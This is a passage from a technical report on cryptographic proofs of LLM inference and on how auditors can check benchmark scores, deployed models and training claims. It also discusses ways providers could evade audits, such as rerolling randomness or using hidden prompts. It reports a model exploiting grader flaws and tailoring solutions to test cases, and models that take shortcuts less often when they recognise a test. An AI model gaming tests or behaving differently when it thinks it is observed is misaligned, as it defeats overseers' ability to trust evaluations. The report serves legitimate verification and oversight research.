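This formula doesn't depend on the size of the benchmark. Proving all 14,042 MMLU questions with FlashProve would take about 36 GPU-hours, while proving 458 would take about 70 minutes. If every proof passes, the verifier can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of the answers are false, and so that cheating has raised the score by less than one percentage point. Lowering that limit to a tenth of a point takes about 4,600 proofs, or about a third of the exam.

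This calculation assumes that the provider gets only one draw. If the random choices come from a hash of the record, a provider who dislikes the selection can change a trivial detail and get a new selection. With 458 checks, about one selection in a hundred misses every false answer, so a cheating provider would need about a hundred tries. Tries can be very quick. Lim and Yong measured 12.5 milliseconds per try for GPT-2 on a laptop.

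A provider with Q tries escapes with probability at most Q(1 − f)^k, so the verifier has to choose k large enough to make even this product tiny. *FlashProve-Next* allows for 2^64 tries and requires an error below 2^−40. If half of the computation is bad, each check halves the chance of escape:

2^64 · 2^−k ≤ 2^−40, so k ≥ 104

*FlashProve-Next* reserves half of the permitted error for other parts of the proof, which raises the number to 105. The same formulas give these figures for smaller cheats:

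| False share of the record | Checks for 99% detection, one draw | Checks for an error below 2^−40, with 2^64 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 | 105 |
| 10% | 44 | 691 |
| 1% | 459 | 7,242 |
| 0.1% | 4,603 | About 72,700 |

A verifier can avoid most of the extra checks by waiting until the provider has committed, then supplying the randomness itself or taking it from a public source. But this works only if the provider has exactly one accepted record for each request. As Lim and Yong note, a provider who registers several records and later picks one can again retry until it gets a sample it likes. Someone trustworthy therefore has to run a register of commitments, which Lim and Yong's software doesn't include.

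### Sampling whole replies

The simplest option is to sample complete replies. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes auditing fewer than one request in 100,000. Verifying a request with its method takes hundreds of times longer than running the model, but auditing so few reduces an honest provider's throughput by less than 1%.

By the same formula, if a provider swaps models on 10% of requests, 44 audits will catch at least one swap with 99% probability. At one audit per 100,000 requests, those 44 audits span about 4.4 million requests. This rate is acceptable for detecting habitual cheating, but it gives almost no protection to a customer who cares about one particular reply.

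Three designs from 2026 offer some evidence about each reply by sampling parts of its computation. This is harder than sampling benchmark answers, where one false answer in a thousand changes the score by at most a tenth of a percentage point. A model's layers form a chain, so with a small f, one false layer can still change the whole reply, even if every later layer correctly processes what it receives.

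### Proving a few layers

Lim and Yong divide a model into chunks, roughly two per layer, and commit to the activations at every boundary between them. Neighbouring chunks share the committed values, so the provider can't use one set of values for the chunk below and another for the chunk above. The provider always proves the chunk that takes in the prompt and the chunk that produces the answer, plus a random selection of the others.

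On TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion weights, proving seven of 47 chunks took 277 seconds and produced a 1.8-megabyte proof, while proving all 47 took 1,256 seconds and produced a 26-megabyte proof. In the largest test, on Llama-2-70B, the prover committed to 163 chunks and proved five in 21 minutes. Checking the proof took 46 seconds. The text could be at most eight tokens long, and the integer run took another 13.5 hours on ordinary processors. The test was run only once, and nobody has proved all 163 chunks.

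Only three of those five chunks were drawn at random from the 161 candidates. Three samples would catch the cheat 88% of the time if half of the candidates were bad, but only 1.9% of the time (3/161) if just one were. With one bad candidate, it would take 37 independent audits of the same fault to make detection more likely than not, and 160 to reach 95%.

The prover can also combine several requests into one proof. Proving twelve short requests to TinyLlama together took 182 seconds, compared with an estimated 1,188 seconds separately. But all twelve share one random selection, so the verifier gets one chance of detection instead of twelve.

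The system drops the zero-knowledge property, and its tests used insecure parameters. Its proofs also cover an integer version of the model, which differs noticeably from the original. The integer TinyLlama chose the same most likely token as the floating-point one at about 85% of positions in a large text sample. When both generated eight tokens from each of 16 prompts, all eight matched for only five prompts.

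### Following one path through the network

Anchuri and colleagues check individual numbers instead of layers, and they don't prove the arithmetic. The provider puts every activation of the run into a Merkle tree and sends the verifier the root. The verifier picks one number in the output at random. The provider reveals that number, all the numbers from the layer below that feed into it, and the committed weights that connect them. If the inputs are 2 and 3 and the weights are 4 and −1, the weighted sum is 5, and the verifier checks that applying the layer's function to 5 gives the revealed number. The verifier then picks one of those inputs at random and repeats the check, layer by layer, until it reaches the prompt.

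Following a path works better than testing scattered numbers because similar models often match in their early layers and differ only later. The path also connects the answer to the real input.

On Llama-2-7B, committing to a run took 5.8 milliseconds, and checking the opened path took 12 milliseconds. On the same machine, zkLLM took 388 seconds to make a proof and 2.4 seconds to check it. The opened path is about 3.4 megabytes, much larger than zkLLM's 183-kilobyte proof.

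The method is this fast because its guarantee is weaker. It assumes that two models with clearly different outputs also differ widely in their internal activations, so checking almost any path would expose a substitution. Anchuri and colleagues tested this on the chat version of Llama-2-7B and the base model it came from. The two models' weights differ by only about 5%, but their activations differed measurably in every block of layers, with the largest differences near the end. The researchers also tried to forge records that would pass, and failed on all 3.5 million paths they examined in their main test on the language model.

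These results are evidence that the method catches a provider who simply runs another model, but they don't rule out a cleverer forger. Anchuri and colleagues leave security against arbitrary cheating by language model providers as an open problem. If a forger could confine the inconsistency to one number in a layer of 4,096, a random path would have at most a 1 in 4,096 chance of hitting it. By the sampling formula, detecting it with 99% probability would take nearly 19,000 paths, or roughly 64 gigabytes of openings.

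Each opening also reveals weights and activations, so the method currently suits open models. Anchuri and colleagues suggest wrapping the path check in a zero-knowledge proof, which should still take far less work than proving the whole network. The verifier also has to take part live, because the researchers haven't found a secure way to replace its random choices with a hash.

### Checking the floating-point run itself

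*FlashProve-Next* samples steps from the run that produced the customer's reply instead of repeating the run in integers. While the model runs in ordinary floating point, the server records the inputs and outputs of its matrix multiplications and attention steps. The prover later commits to this record. For each sampled step, it computes a reference result from the recorded inputs inside the proof and shows that the recorded output differs from the reference by no more than the chip's allowed rounding error.

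For example, bfloat16 can represent numbers between 64 and 128 only in steps of 0.5. If the reference result is 100.2, the chip should store 100. The allowance for storing a number of this size is about 0.4, so 100 passes and 101 fails, unless errors from a long sum justify a larger allowance. In tests, the typical allowance ranged from 0.4% to 2.9% of the result, depending on the operation. Each check starts from the numbers the chip used, so the allowances don't grow from layer to layer.

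This could solve the problem of honest replies that a provider can't prove. In one test, none of about 393,000 honest steps from two small models fell outside the limits. In a second test, which covered five models with up to 30 billion weights, none of 1.8 million matrix steps did. The result depends on the server's settings. With a default PyTorch setting, some errors were up to 39 times the limit. Changing the settings to keep errors within the limits reduced throughput by 1% to 3%.

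The checks could also catch common ways of saving money. On Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 600 million weights, swapping in another model or rounding the weights to 4 or 8 bits made most of the computation bad. *FlashProve-Next* also counts a step as bad if one of the few steps feeding into it was bad, and by that measure all of the computation was bad.

The samples come from three pools, which cover processing the input, generating the reply and choosing tokens. Each pool needs 105 samples, so a proof needs 315. If the verifier supplies the randomness and accepts a weaker guarantee, with at most 2^30 tries and an error of 2^−20, each pool needs 51 samples and the total falls to 153.

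| Model | Samples | Total proving time | Proof size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, first version | 315 | 3,878 s | 150 MB | 12 s |
| Qwen3-0.6B, newer version | 153 | 570 s | 8 MB | 11 s |
| Qwen3-4B, newer version | 6 | 273 s | 8 MB | 7 s |

The newer version ran on a larger GPU, so the two results for Qwen3-0.6B don't show how much of the difference came from better software or fewer samples. The six samples used for the 4-billion-weight model are a development setting and give little protection. A test with a 30-billion-weight model covered only one component of the system and revealed the weights it used, so the complete results with hidden weights are all on small models. The written argument for zero knowledge covers the first version, not the newer one.

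Sampling hasn't yet made these proofs fast. The 570 seconds is about 103 times as long as the ordinary run. FlashProve's ratio is 70 to 95 and covers every step, though it isn't directly comparable because its baseline is more efficient. Sable, which doesn't hide the weights, took 398 seconds to prove a complete run of a model more than fifty times larger. Part of the difference comes from secrecy, because *FlashProve-Next* hides even which steps it sampled, so the proof has to treat a sampled attention step as if it covered the longest text allowed.

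The method should compare better on large models, because the number of samples doesn't grow with model size, but nobody has demonstrated this with a full set of samples. For now, *FlashProve-Next* would keep the total proving cost near the cost of serving by proving at most 1% of replies. Recording every run also reduced throughput by 1% to 13% on Qwen3-4B.

### What a sample can miss

The 315 samples guarantee detection only if at least half of the computation or half of the tokens in a pool are bad. The guarantee doesn't cover a provider who stays just below that threshold on every reply. Lowering the threshold to 10% raises the number of samples to 2,073 and multiplies the proving work by about 6.6.

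Below the threshold, random checks may still catch a false token. If 1% of the tokens are false, 105 checks have a 65% chance of finding at least one. But a provider who can retry needs only about three attempts on average to get a selection with no false tokens, so the checks offer little protection unless the randomness comes from a source outside the provider.

*FlashProve-Next* sets its thresholds based on how much money a provider could save by cheating. A provider who swaps models to halve its costs has to falsify a large part of the computation. One who falsifies 1% saves only about 1%, so failing to catch it hardly matters in a billing dispute.

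A developer facing a safety test has a different motive. It may be willing to pay for the full computation but want to change only a few answers, or the word that turns compliance into a refusal. *FlashProve-Next* explicitly excludes such small changes from its guarantee. The path method's assumption is also weak here, because a model altered to behave differently on a few rare prompts may differ little from the original on the rest.

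Suppose a safety test has 1,000 prompts and the committed model gives dangerous answers to ten. A developer who replaces those ten answers can report a perfect result. To catch this with 99% probability, the verifier needs proofs for about 370 randomly chosen prompts, with none picked twice. If the model fails on only one prompt, the verifier needs 990 proofs.

At that point the verifier may as well ask for all 1,000. If each prompt and reply fits into 1,024 tokens, FlashProve could prove the whole test in under three GPU-hours, for about $8 at $3 an hour. Sampling saves the most on the millions of replies a service sends each day, where missing a few cases also affects the verifier's conclusion least.

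Rounding tolerances also allow deviations that checking more samples can't catch. Lim and Yong cite a construction by Or Zamir in which small deviations at each layer steer the final result, although every layer passes its own check. The networks are specially built, but they show that small errors in every layer don't always add up to a small error in the answer. Long texts make the problem worse because a provider could leave out words that barely affect each attention step. *FlashProve-Next* estimates that, in the best case for the provider, this could save up to 37% of the computation at 32,000 tokens without failing a check, even with an additional measurement designed to limit such omissions.

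### When a penalty is enough

A low chance of detection can still deter a provider who cares about money. Let g be what the provider gains by cheating on one reply, a the share of replies that verifiers audit, p the chance that an audit catches the cheat, and F the penalty. Cheating loses money on average if

a · p · F > g

Suppose a cheaper model saves a tenth of a cent per reply, verifiers audit one reply in 100,000, and each audit requires a proof of the whole reply, so p = 1. A penalty of more than $100 for each false reply caught would make the substitution unprofitable, and a commercial contract could easily include one. With p = 3/161, as for one bad chunk in the 70-billion-weight test, the penalty has to be 54 times the gain even if verifiers audit every reply, and 537 times if they audit one in ten.

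Penalties deter cheating less when honest replies can also fail an audit. If the integer and floating-point models disagree on 0.1% of tokens, about 63% of honest 1,000-token replies would fail. Cheating would then raise the chance of failing by only 37 percentage points, so the $100 penalty would have to rise to about $270. An honest provider would pay an average of 0.17 cents per reply in penalties, which is more than a cheat saves by swapping models. Penalties are therefore practical only if honest runs almost always pass, and this is a strong reason to check the floating-point run directly.

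The penalty must also apply when a provider refuses an audit, since otherwise it could withhold the proof whenever the sample would expose cheating. The calculation also suits cheating that brings small, repeated gains. A provider who swaps models every day risks being caught every day, and Anchuri and colleagues rely on this repetition when they argue that modest detection rates can be acceptable. But a developer who has to pass one safety test before releasing a valuable model takes that risk only once, and the release may be worth more than any fine a court could collect.

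## What does a valid proof leave unverified?

Suppose a developer commits to its weights, proves that they scored 90% on a test, and later attaches a valid proof to a customer's reply. Suppose also that the proof system has no flaws and that the integer version of the model behaves like the served one. The customer then knows that the committed weights produced both the test answers and the reply, but not whether the score means what it seems to mean. Other proofs could settle some of the remaining doubts, but cryptography can't settle the rest.

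### Training on the test

A model that has memorised the answer key gets a high score with a valid proof, because the proof verifies that the committed weights produced the answers, not whether the model had memorised them.

Benchmark designers usually can't rule out that a model trained on material related to the test. *Neural Theorem Proving for Verification Conditions* (2026) presents a benchmark of logical statements that tools derive from computer programs to verify those programs. The programs are public, so a model may have trained on them. The paper argues that leaks are very unlikely to matter because the derivation is complicated, the tools rarely store the statements, and a search found no leaked proofs. These are good reasons, but outsiders can't search a secret training set.

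A commitment closes this gap if it was made before the questions were written, which is why *zkLLMPoT* has the developer commit first. For an old public test, an auditor can still look for signs of memorisation. With *zkLLMPoT*, the developer can prove the model's loss on one text that the auditor picks, and an unusually low loss suggests that the model trained on that text. For example, if a model gives each token of ordinary exam prose a probability of about 0.25, its loss is 1.39 per token. If it gives each token of one question a probability of 0.9, its loss is only 0.11 per token, and it may have memorised that question.

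The auditor could compare this loss with the loss on a paraphrase written after the commitment. The result would not be conclusive, because stock phrases also have a low loss, and training on reworded questions would produce a smaller difference.

To rule out training on questions from old tests, the developer would have to commit to its training data, prove that the weights came from that data, and prove that no document in it contains a test question. Exact copies are easy to define, so a proof could exclude them in principle. For translated or reworded questions, someone has to decide how similar a passage must be to count as a copy.

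### Proving only the best run

A developer can also run a benchmark many times and prove only the best result. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering each of 500 questions correctly, independently on every run. Its score typically varies by about two percentage points between runs. The best of 20 runs will average about 74%, and the best of 100 about 75%. Real models answer many questions the same way every time, so repetition alone raises the score less, but the developer can also vary the prompt, the sampling settings and the checkpoint.

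These extra runs add little compute because only the winning run needs a proof. A FlashProve proof takes 70 to 95 times the GPU time of an ordinary run, so twenty runs take less than a third of the time of one proof.

Choosing the best attempt at each question has a much larger effect. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 20 attempts. The developer can prove that the successful attempt came from the committed weights without mentioning the others.

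A fixed test protocol prevents this kind of selection. Before the questions arrive, the developer publishes Com(W) and a protocol that sets the prompt template, sampling settings, number of attempts, tools and grading rule. The auditor then releases the questions and a random number R. For attempt j at question i, the model has to use

seed(i, j) = hash(R, i, j)

The developer has nothing left to choose, so only one score can now be proved for these weights. A score-only proof could check the whole protocol, including the number of attempts.

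The developer can still enter many models and publicise the winner. With 10,000 new questions and a margin of two percentage points, one bad model has at most about a 0.07% chance of passing, by the earlier bound. If the developer enters 100 bad models, the chance that at least one passes could be as high as 7%. The auditor therefore has to count the entries and publish the failures along with the passes. Cryptography can make each entry permanent, but it can't stop a developer from going to a second auditor without mentioning the first.

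### Tests that measure the wrong thing

A developer can prove a benchmark score even if the grader made mistakes. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 handled a task from TerminalBench 4.0, a benchmark for agents that work at a command line. The task had exploitable flaws. Fable did an unusual amount of work outside the function that the grader metered, and it tailored its solution to the test cases. If a run like this passes, the developer can prove that it passed, but the pass isn't good evidence of the skill the task was designed to test.

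Human graders can be wrong as well. On another benchmark, Fable's descriptions of some of its solutions gave slightly different numbers from the ones in the code. The grading program marked these solutions as cheating, but peralice at first suspected a bug in the program because the descriptions sounded honest.

Faulty questions can also make a model look worse than it is. *Neural Theorem Proving for Verification Conditions* warns that bugs in the tools may have made some of its statements impossible for any model to prove. All of them should be provable, since they come from software that people have already verified.

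Better grading can narrow this gap. On programming tasks, for instance, the grader could require a machine-checked proof that the program meets a specification instead of testing it on a few cases. Someone still has to write the right specification. People also have to decide whether a set of questions measures medical knowledge or good judgement.

### Models that recognise a test

Even a well-designed test can mislead if the model behaves differently when it recognises the test. peralice measured this with a honeypot, a task with a tempting shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls these results very tentative because they come from a couple of days' work.

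A developer could use the same commitment to prove either of Fable 5.2's cheating rates. Both would be true of the weights, but a reader who saw only the 7% rate would expect far less cheating than customers would encounter.

Anthropic checks its models for this kind of awareness. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states reviews transcripts of safety audits, and a judge scores how much awareness of the test affected the model's behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether this made Mythos behave better or worse, or by how much.

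Chinese models also show this effect. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that they went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of US models within a few months. The finding comes from Neo Research, and the models include Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*).

The evidence is mixed on whether models behave better when they recognise a test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared tests with real use at OpenAI, on long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models studied did worse in the tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the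 test was for did, and the direction of the change depended on whether the stated purpose was right or wrong.

This may partly explain the honeypot result, because the added line mentioned agent behaviour and so hinted at the test's purpose. It also means that subtracting a few points from a proved safety score can't correct it for test awareness.

An auditor can measure how a particular cue affects the committed model by giving it the same tasks with and without the cue and asking for proofs of both scores, although this covers only cues that the auditor thinks of. The auditor could also sample real requests, which don't come from a test, from a record that the provider has committed to. But customers may not want an auditor to read their requests, and the most dangerous situations may never appear in the sample. Cryptography can't show whether a model would behave the same way in a situation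 that nobody has tried.

### Prompts, filters and tools around the model

The model is only one part of the system that customers use. For example, the system card for Claude Fable, quoted in Willison (2026), lists three ways to secretly weaken replies about developing frontier models: modifying the prompt, steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning.

A proof of inference would catch some of these more easily than others. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning usually adds a small set of weights to the model, so the weights in use no longer match the commitment. A steering vector is a list of numbers that the server adds to the activations at some layer, a step that the published architecture doesn't contain. With either method, the provider couldn't produce a valid proof for the weakened reply. Modifying the prompt leaves the weights and the architecture unchanged. The proof fails if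 its claim specifies the exact text that the customer sent, but passes if the claim allows a secret system prompt that the provider hasn't committed to.

Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic expected the restriction to affect roughly 0.03% of traffic and later decided to make it visible to users. At that rate, an auditor who picked requests at random would need about 15,000 proofs for a 99% chance of including an affected one. Sending requests that the provider might treat differently would be much quicker. Forethought warns that a company could also apply hidden changes to one political party or even one person, and an auditor's own requests might never trigger those changes.

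*FlashProve-Next* would close much of this gap by committing to the hidden prompts, the templates that insert them, and the rules for sampling and stopping, along with the weights. Each request also includes a fresh number from the customer, which prevents the provider from reusing a stored reply. But the customer learns only that the provider used the committed set-up. Every proof would still pass if the committed prompt included an instruction to favour one company's products. To rule that out, someone the customer trusts would have to read the prompt, or the provider would have to prove something about its contents.

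Hidden prompts can affect benchmark scores too. In *Large Language Models’ Reasoning Stalls*, McGinness and Baumgartner (2025) tested models from December 2023 and August 2024 on logic problems. They traced almost all the improvement since GPT-4 either to hidden system prompts or to training models to reason step by step without being asked. These models are now old, but the result shows that it can be hard for an outsider to tell whether a higher score comes from a better model or just a better prompt.

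A proof that covers only the model doesn't show whether a filter was used with it. A developer could prove a safety score for a model with a filter that blocks dangerous requests, then serve the model without the filter. To reveal this, the commitment has to include the filter, and each later proof has to show what the filter decided. If the filter is another model, the provider can commit to it separately. *FlashProve-Next* suggests this approach for external classifiers, which its first version doesn't cover.

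The software that runs an agent is an ordinary program, so a zkVM could in principle prove its steps, though with much higher overhead than FlashProve. But neither that proof nor a website's signature can show that a tool's output is true.

### Unproved answers and other models

A proof covers only one answer, as in the challenge scheme of South and colleagues. A provider that recognises an auditor's account could use the tested model for the auditor and a cheaper one for everyone else.

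A public record could prevent this. The provider would sign a receipt for every reply and publish a Merkle root that fixes the whole day's record. Customers could check that the record includes their replies, and the auditor would choose from the complete record which replies to have proved. *FlashProve-Next* points out that a signed receipt is only a statement by the provider, the party that might be cheating. But if a reply is missing from the record, its receipt would be evidence against the provider. If the provider leaves out 1,000 replies and 1% of customers check at random, the chance that nobody notices is about 1 in 23,000.

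This method depends on customers who hold receipts, so it can't cover a model that a developer uses only in-house. The developer could truthfully prove everything about its public model while running a stronger, unannounced one. A proof also doesn't identify the chips that did the work. In *FlashProve-Next*, for example, the proof shows only that the provider holds a valid record of the computation. To rule out other models, an outsider needs evidence about the developer's hardware and what it was doing.

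### Where the weights came from

A dated commitment shows that the weights existed by that date. It doesn't show when the developer finished training them, or whether the developer trained them at all. Someone who stole a competitor's weights could commit to them and prove answers just as well. *Hollow-LLM Attack* demonstrates that a proof can also be valid when the committed model is smaller, or takes less compute to run, than its declared architecture suggests.

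A proof of training could verify some of this history. Xia and colleagues describe how such a proof covers each training step. In a step, the model makes predictions on committed data, and the training program works out how each weight contributed to the errors and updates the weights. The prover can then combine the step proofs into one certificate for the whole run. Other proofs check only a property of the training, such as whether the developer added the promised random noise to protect people's data.

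Complete proofs of training are still far too slow for large models. *zkLLMPoT* cites a system called Kaizen that takes about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, a small image classifier. A run of 100,000 steps would take nearly three years to prove at that rate.

A design from June 2026 avoids most of this work by sampling. In Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, the procedure is as follows:

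1. Before training, the developer commits to the architecture, the data and the initial weights.
2. During training, its GPUs publish hashes of intermediate results at every step, while the auditor's devices record hashes of the traffic between computers.
3. The auditor picks steps to check. The developer reruns them and proves that the results match both sets of hashes.

Without the auditor's devices, the developer could invent a consistent set of hashes for a training run that never took place. Cryptography alone can't rule this out, so the auditor also needs some physical access to the data centre.

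Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the scheme would add 2% to 10% to the cost of a $100 million training run, and that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months. An earlier estimate put the overhead of proving training at about 500,000 times. The new figures are mostly projections, and the paper lists 13 open problems. The design also excludes mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Both are increasingly important to the most capable models, so a first version would not cover a large part of how companies build them.

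*ZKPROV* (2025) notes that proofs of inference don't show which data set a model was trained on. It proposes a way to prove that a reply came from a model trained on data approved by an authority, without revealing the data or the model. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which the developer commits to the data and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. Auditors can then ask the developer to prove the result of a calculation on the data and weights, such as a search for test questions or copyrighted text.

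Even then, the proof starts from the files the developer committed to. It can show that a particular document was among them, but not whether the document is accurate, whether its author agreed to its use, or whether another company's model wrote it. Answering those questions requires outside records, such as licences or signatures from the data's suppliers.

### Why a low score shows less than a high one

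The gaps matter in different ways for claims that a model can do something and claims that it can't. One example is enough to show that a model can find a new kind of security flaw. Choosing the best of a thousand attempts doesn't undermine this claim, though it hides how often the model fails. A proved success is strong evidence that the committed weights have the ability, as long as the model can't have memorised the answer or found it by luck.

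A claim that a model can't do something covers every possible prompt, tool and number of attempts. A proved low score on a test of a dangerous skill shows only that the model didn't succeed under the test's conditions. The developer may have used a poor prompt or allowed too few attempts. The model may have recognised the test and given worse answers because of it. Someone could also fine-tune the model later to bring out the skill, and the proof wouldn't cover the new weights.

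Suppose a developer proves that its model failed all 1,000 tasks in a random sample. An auditor can then be 95% confident that the model's success rate on such tasks is below about 0.3%. But if the rate were just under 0.3%, someone who tried 1,000 times would still have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To be equally confident that 1,000 tries have less than a 1% chance of producing even one success, the auditor would need about 300,000 proved failures.

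For short replies, FlashProve would need about 775 GPU-hours to produce that many proofs, or roughly $2,300 at $3 an hour, so cost isn't the main obstacle. The statistics apply only to prompts drawn the same way as the sample, so random sampling gives little protection against a determined attacker who searches for the unusual prompt that works.

A developer wants a high score on a test of useful skills, so auditors have to watch for memorised answers and selected runs. On a test of dangerous skills, the developer wants a low score, and the easiest way to get one is not to try very hard to make the model succeed. Fixing the protocol doesn't help if the protocol calls for little effort. The auditor should therefore choose the prompts and tools and do everything possible to draw out the dangerous skills. Proofs can then confirm that the auditor was working with the committed model throughout,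 but the value of a low score as evidence still depends on how good the auditor's attempts were.

Proof that the model gave one dangerous reply would refute a claim that it never gives any. But only someone who holds the weights can produce that proof, and a developer won't produce evidence against itself unless it is obliged to.

A proof could in principle cover every input instead of a sample, much as FairZK's limit on unfairness does for simple networks. But nobody knows how to turn a claim about a language model, such as "it can't help anyone build a weapon", into a precise formula.

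### What each claim still needs

| Claim | What a valid proof establishes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| "This reply came from the advertised model." | The committed weights produce this reply to this prompt. | Whether the commitment belongs to the advertised model, and what any hidden prompts or filters did |
| "The model scored 90% on this test." | The committed weights gave answers that earn 90% under the stated grading rule. | Whether the model trained on the questions, and how many runs the developer tried |
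| "The model is good at medicine." | It reached a certain score on a medical test. | Whether the test measures medical skill |
| "The model behaves safely." | It gave acceptable answers to the test prompts. | How it behaves on other prompts, especially when it doesn't suspect a test |
| "The model has this dangerous skill." | It completed tasks that call for the skill. | Whether it memorised the answers, and how often it succeeds |
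| "The model lacks this dangerous skill." | It failed the tasks under the test conditions. | What it could do with better prompts, more attempts, other tools or further training |
| "All customers get the tested model." | The proved replies match the tested model's commitment. | All other replies, unless the auditor can sample from a complete record |
| "The developer has no stronger model." | Nothing. | The whole claim, which requires evidence about the developer's hardware |
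| "The developer trained the model only on approved data." | Nothing, unless the developer also proves the training. | Where the data came from, even with a proof of training |

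## When would a regulator or treaty partner choose a proof over other checks?

A regulator has other ways to find out which model a company is running. It can require chips that report what software they loaded, re-run the model in a guarded facility, compare numerical fingerprints of the run, or send in an evaluator with direct access to the model. These checks usually take far less computation than a proof, but each requires trust in a chip maker, a facility or an evaluator, which a proof would make unnecessary.

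### Chips that report what they run

A trusted execution environment is a protected region of a chip. The chip encrypts the region's memory so that the machine's operator can't read it, hashes the software as it starts, and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. An outsider then checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hash with that of the approved software (Gloria Z, 2026, *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*). NVIDIA's H100 GPU has a trusted execution mode, so the check can include the GPU.

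Companies already sell services built this way. Tinfoil (2026), which hosts AI models, publishes a commitment to the weights and ties its server to that commitment. On each request, the customer's software checks that the server is using the committed model. This check serves the same purpose as a proof of inference, without the wait for a prover.

It also takes little extra computation, less than 5% in the pilot with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Unlike FlashProve, it lets the model run in its ordinary floating-point form and allows the hashed software to include the filters around the model.

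The main weakness is the keys. As Gloria Z points out, anyone who holds a chip's key, or can certify a new one, can sign a report about software that never ran. An operator with physical access may also extract secrets by tapping the connection between processor and memory. Other attacks, such as Foreshadow, make the processor expose protected memory to other software on the same machine.

The hash can also omit settings and start-up options that change what the software does, a danger the security firm Trail of Bits stressed when it audited WhatsApp's design. *AViD Workshop 2026* also describes current versions as typically unsuitable for the largest models.

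### Re-running and fingerprints

A verifier can repeat a sample of the runs and compare the results. Each check takes about as much computation as the original run, or more if the verifier has to imitate a different chip. It also requires a record of the conditions, such as GPU type and batch size. At the FAR.AI workshop, Roy Rinberg, who also worked on FlashProve, presented a prototype that handles variation in floating-point results. But the computer repeating the run needs the weights, so the developer has to trust whoever controls that computer.

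Numerical fingerprints make re-running quicker and more tolerant of rounding. In TOPLOC, the provider condenses some of the model's activations into 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. A 1,024-token reply therefore needs about 8 kilobytes, compared with nearly 19 megabytes for a FlashProve proof. The verifier runs the finished text through the model in one pass and compares activations, which can be up to 100 times faster than generating the text. In its designers' tests, TOPLOC caught every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms, even across different types of GPU.

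A provider could still design a forgery to pass those tests. The Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems warns that statistical fingerprinting "can be fooled", but considers zero-knowledge proofs too computationally demanding for real services. Its alternative, CommitLLM, has providers commit to their runs and submit to audits, but is designed for models with public weights.

Another approach suits customers who already use cryptography to hide their prompts from the provider. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) adds a fingerprint check to such a system. It reports that one pass through Llama-2-7B takes a fifteenth as long as with the best zero-knowledge method, though the guarantees are weaker. If that method was zkLLM, the speed advantage may already be gone, because Sable needs only about a fiftieth of zkLLM's time per weight and token.

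### An evaluator with direct access

An evaluator who can work with the weights can fine-tune the model, study its activations and try unplanned prompts. This is the best way to find out whether a model has a dangerous skill. But according to *AViD Workshop 2026*, outside evaluators often have few resources and see little of how developers build their models.

Direct access and proofs work well together. The evaluator can compute the commitment from the weights it examined and the random numbers the developer added to hide them, and publish the commitment with its findings. Later proofs can show that particular replies came from the same model.

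| Check | What someone has to trust | Who handles the weights | Computation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of inference | The cryptography and the verifying program | The developer only | 70–95 times the GPU time of reading the prompt, for FlashProve | Short texts and an integer version of the model |
| Trusted hardware | The chip maker and its keys | The protected chip | Under 5% extra in one pilot | Forged reports and physical attacks |
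| Re-running | The facility that repeats the run | The facility | About one ordinary run per check | Weights could leak from the facility |
| Fingerprints such as TOPLOC | That nobody can fake a matching fingerprint | The verifier | As little as a hundredth of the original run's time | No guarantee against a deliberate forger |
| Direct access | The evaluator's discretion and skill | The evaluator | Mostly staff time | Covers only the copy examined |

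### Is the deployed model the one the regulator evaluated?

A regulator that approves a model for release after testing may want to know that customers get the same model. Participants in the FAR.AI workshop gave this problem a lot of attention because it seems solvable with current methods and has commercial value.

With proofs, the company would commit to the weights before the evaluation, and the regulator would later demand proofs for replies picked at random from a signed record. If it checks 300 replies and all of them pass, the regulator can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the recorded replies came from anything other than the committed weights. FlashProve could make those 300 proofs in under an hour on one H100 if the replies are short and the company serves a model the prover can match exactly.

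A court could check the same proofs years later. By contrast, a report signed by trusted hardware becomes doubtful if researchers later discover that the chip's firmware was vulnerable, since somebody may have exploited the flaw when the chip signed it.

Trusted hardware looks like a better choice than zero-knowledge proofs for most domestic regulators today. The company and the chip maker usually have no reason to conspire, both can be punished for lying, and the method works with long conversations and ordinary arithmetic. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, found in September that none of the four vendors it examined offered zero-knowledge proofs. It rated the proofs "Requires R&D", noting that they had been demonstrated only on small models. FlashProve has since been shown to work on larger models, but its overhead is still nearly a hundredfold.

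A proof is more attractive when a single short answer matters a great deal, or when the regulator has reason to doubt the hardware. A regulator could also use hardware reports for all traffic and proofs for a small sample.

Whether it chooses a proof or another check, the regulator also needs things that neither provides: a complete record of replies, a rule about which updates require a new evaluation, and the power to punish a company that refuses to provide a proof. It also has to decide whether the approval covers only the weights or also the filters and system prompt.

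### Two states that distrust each other's chips

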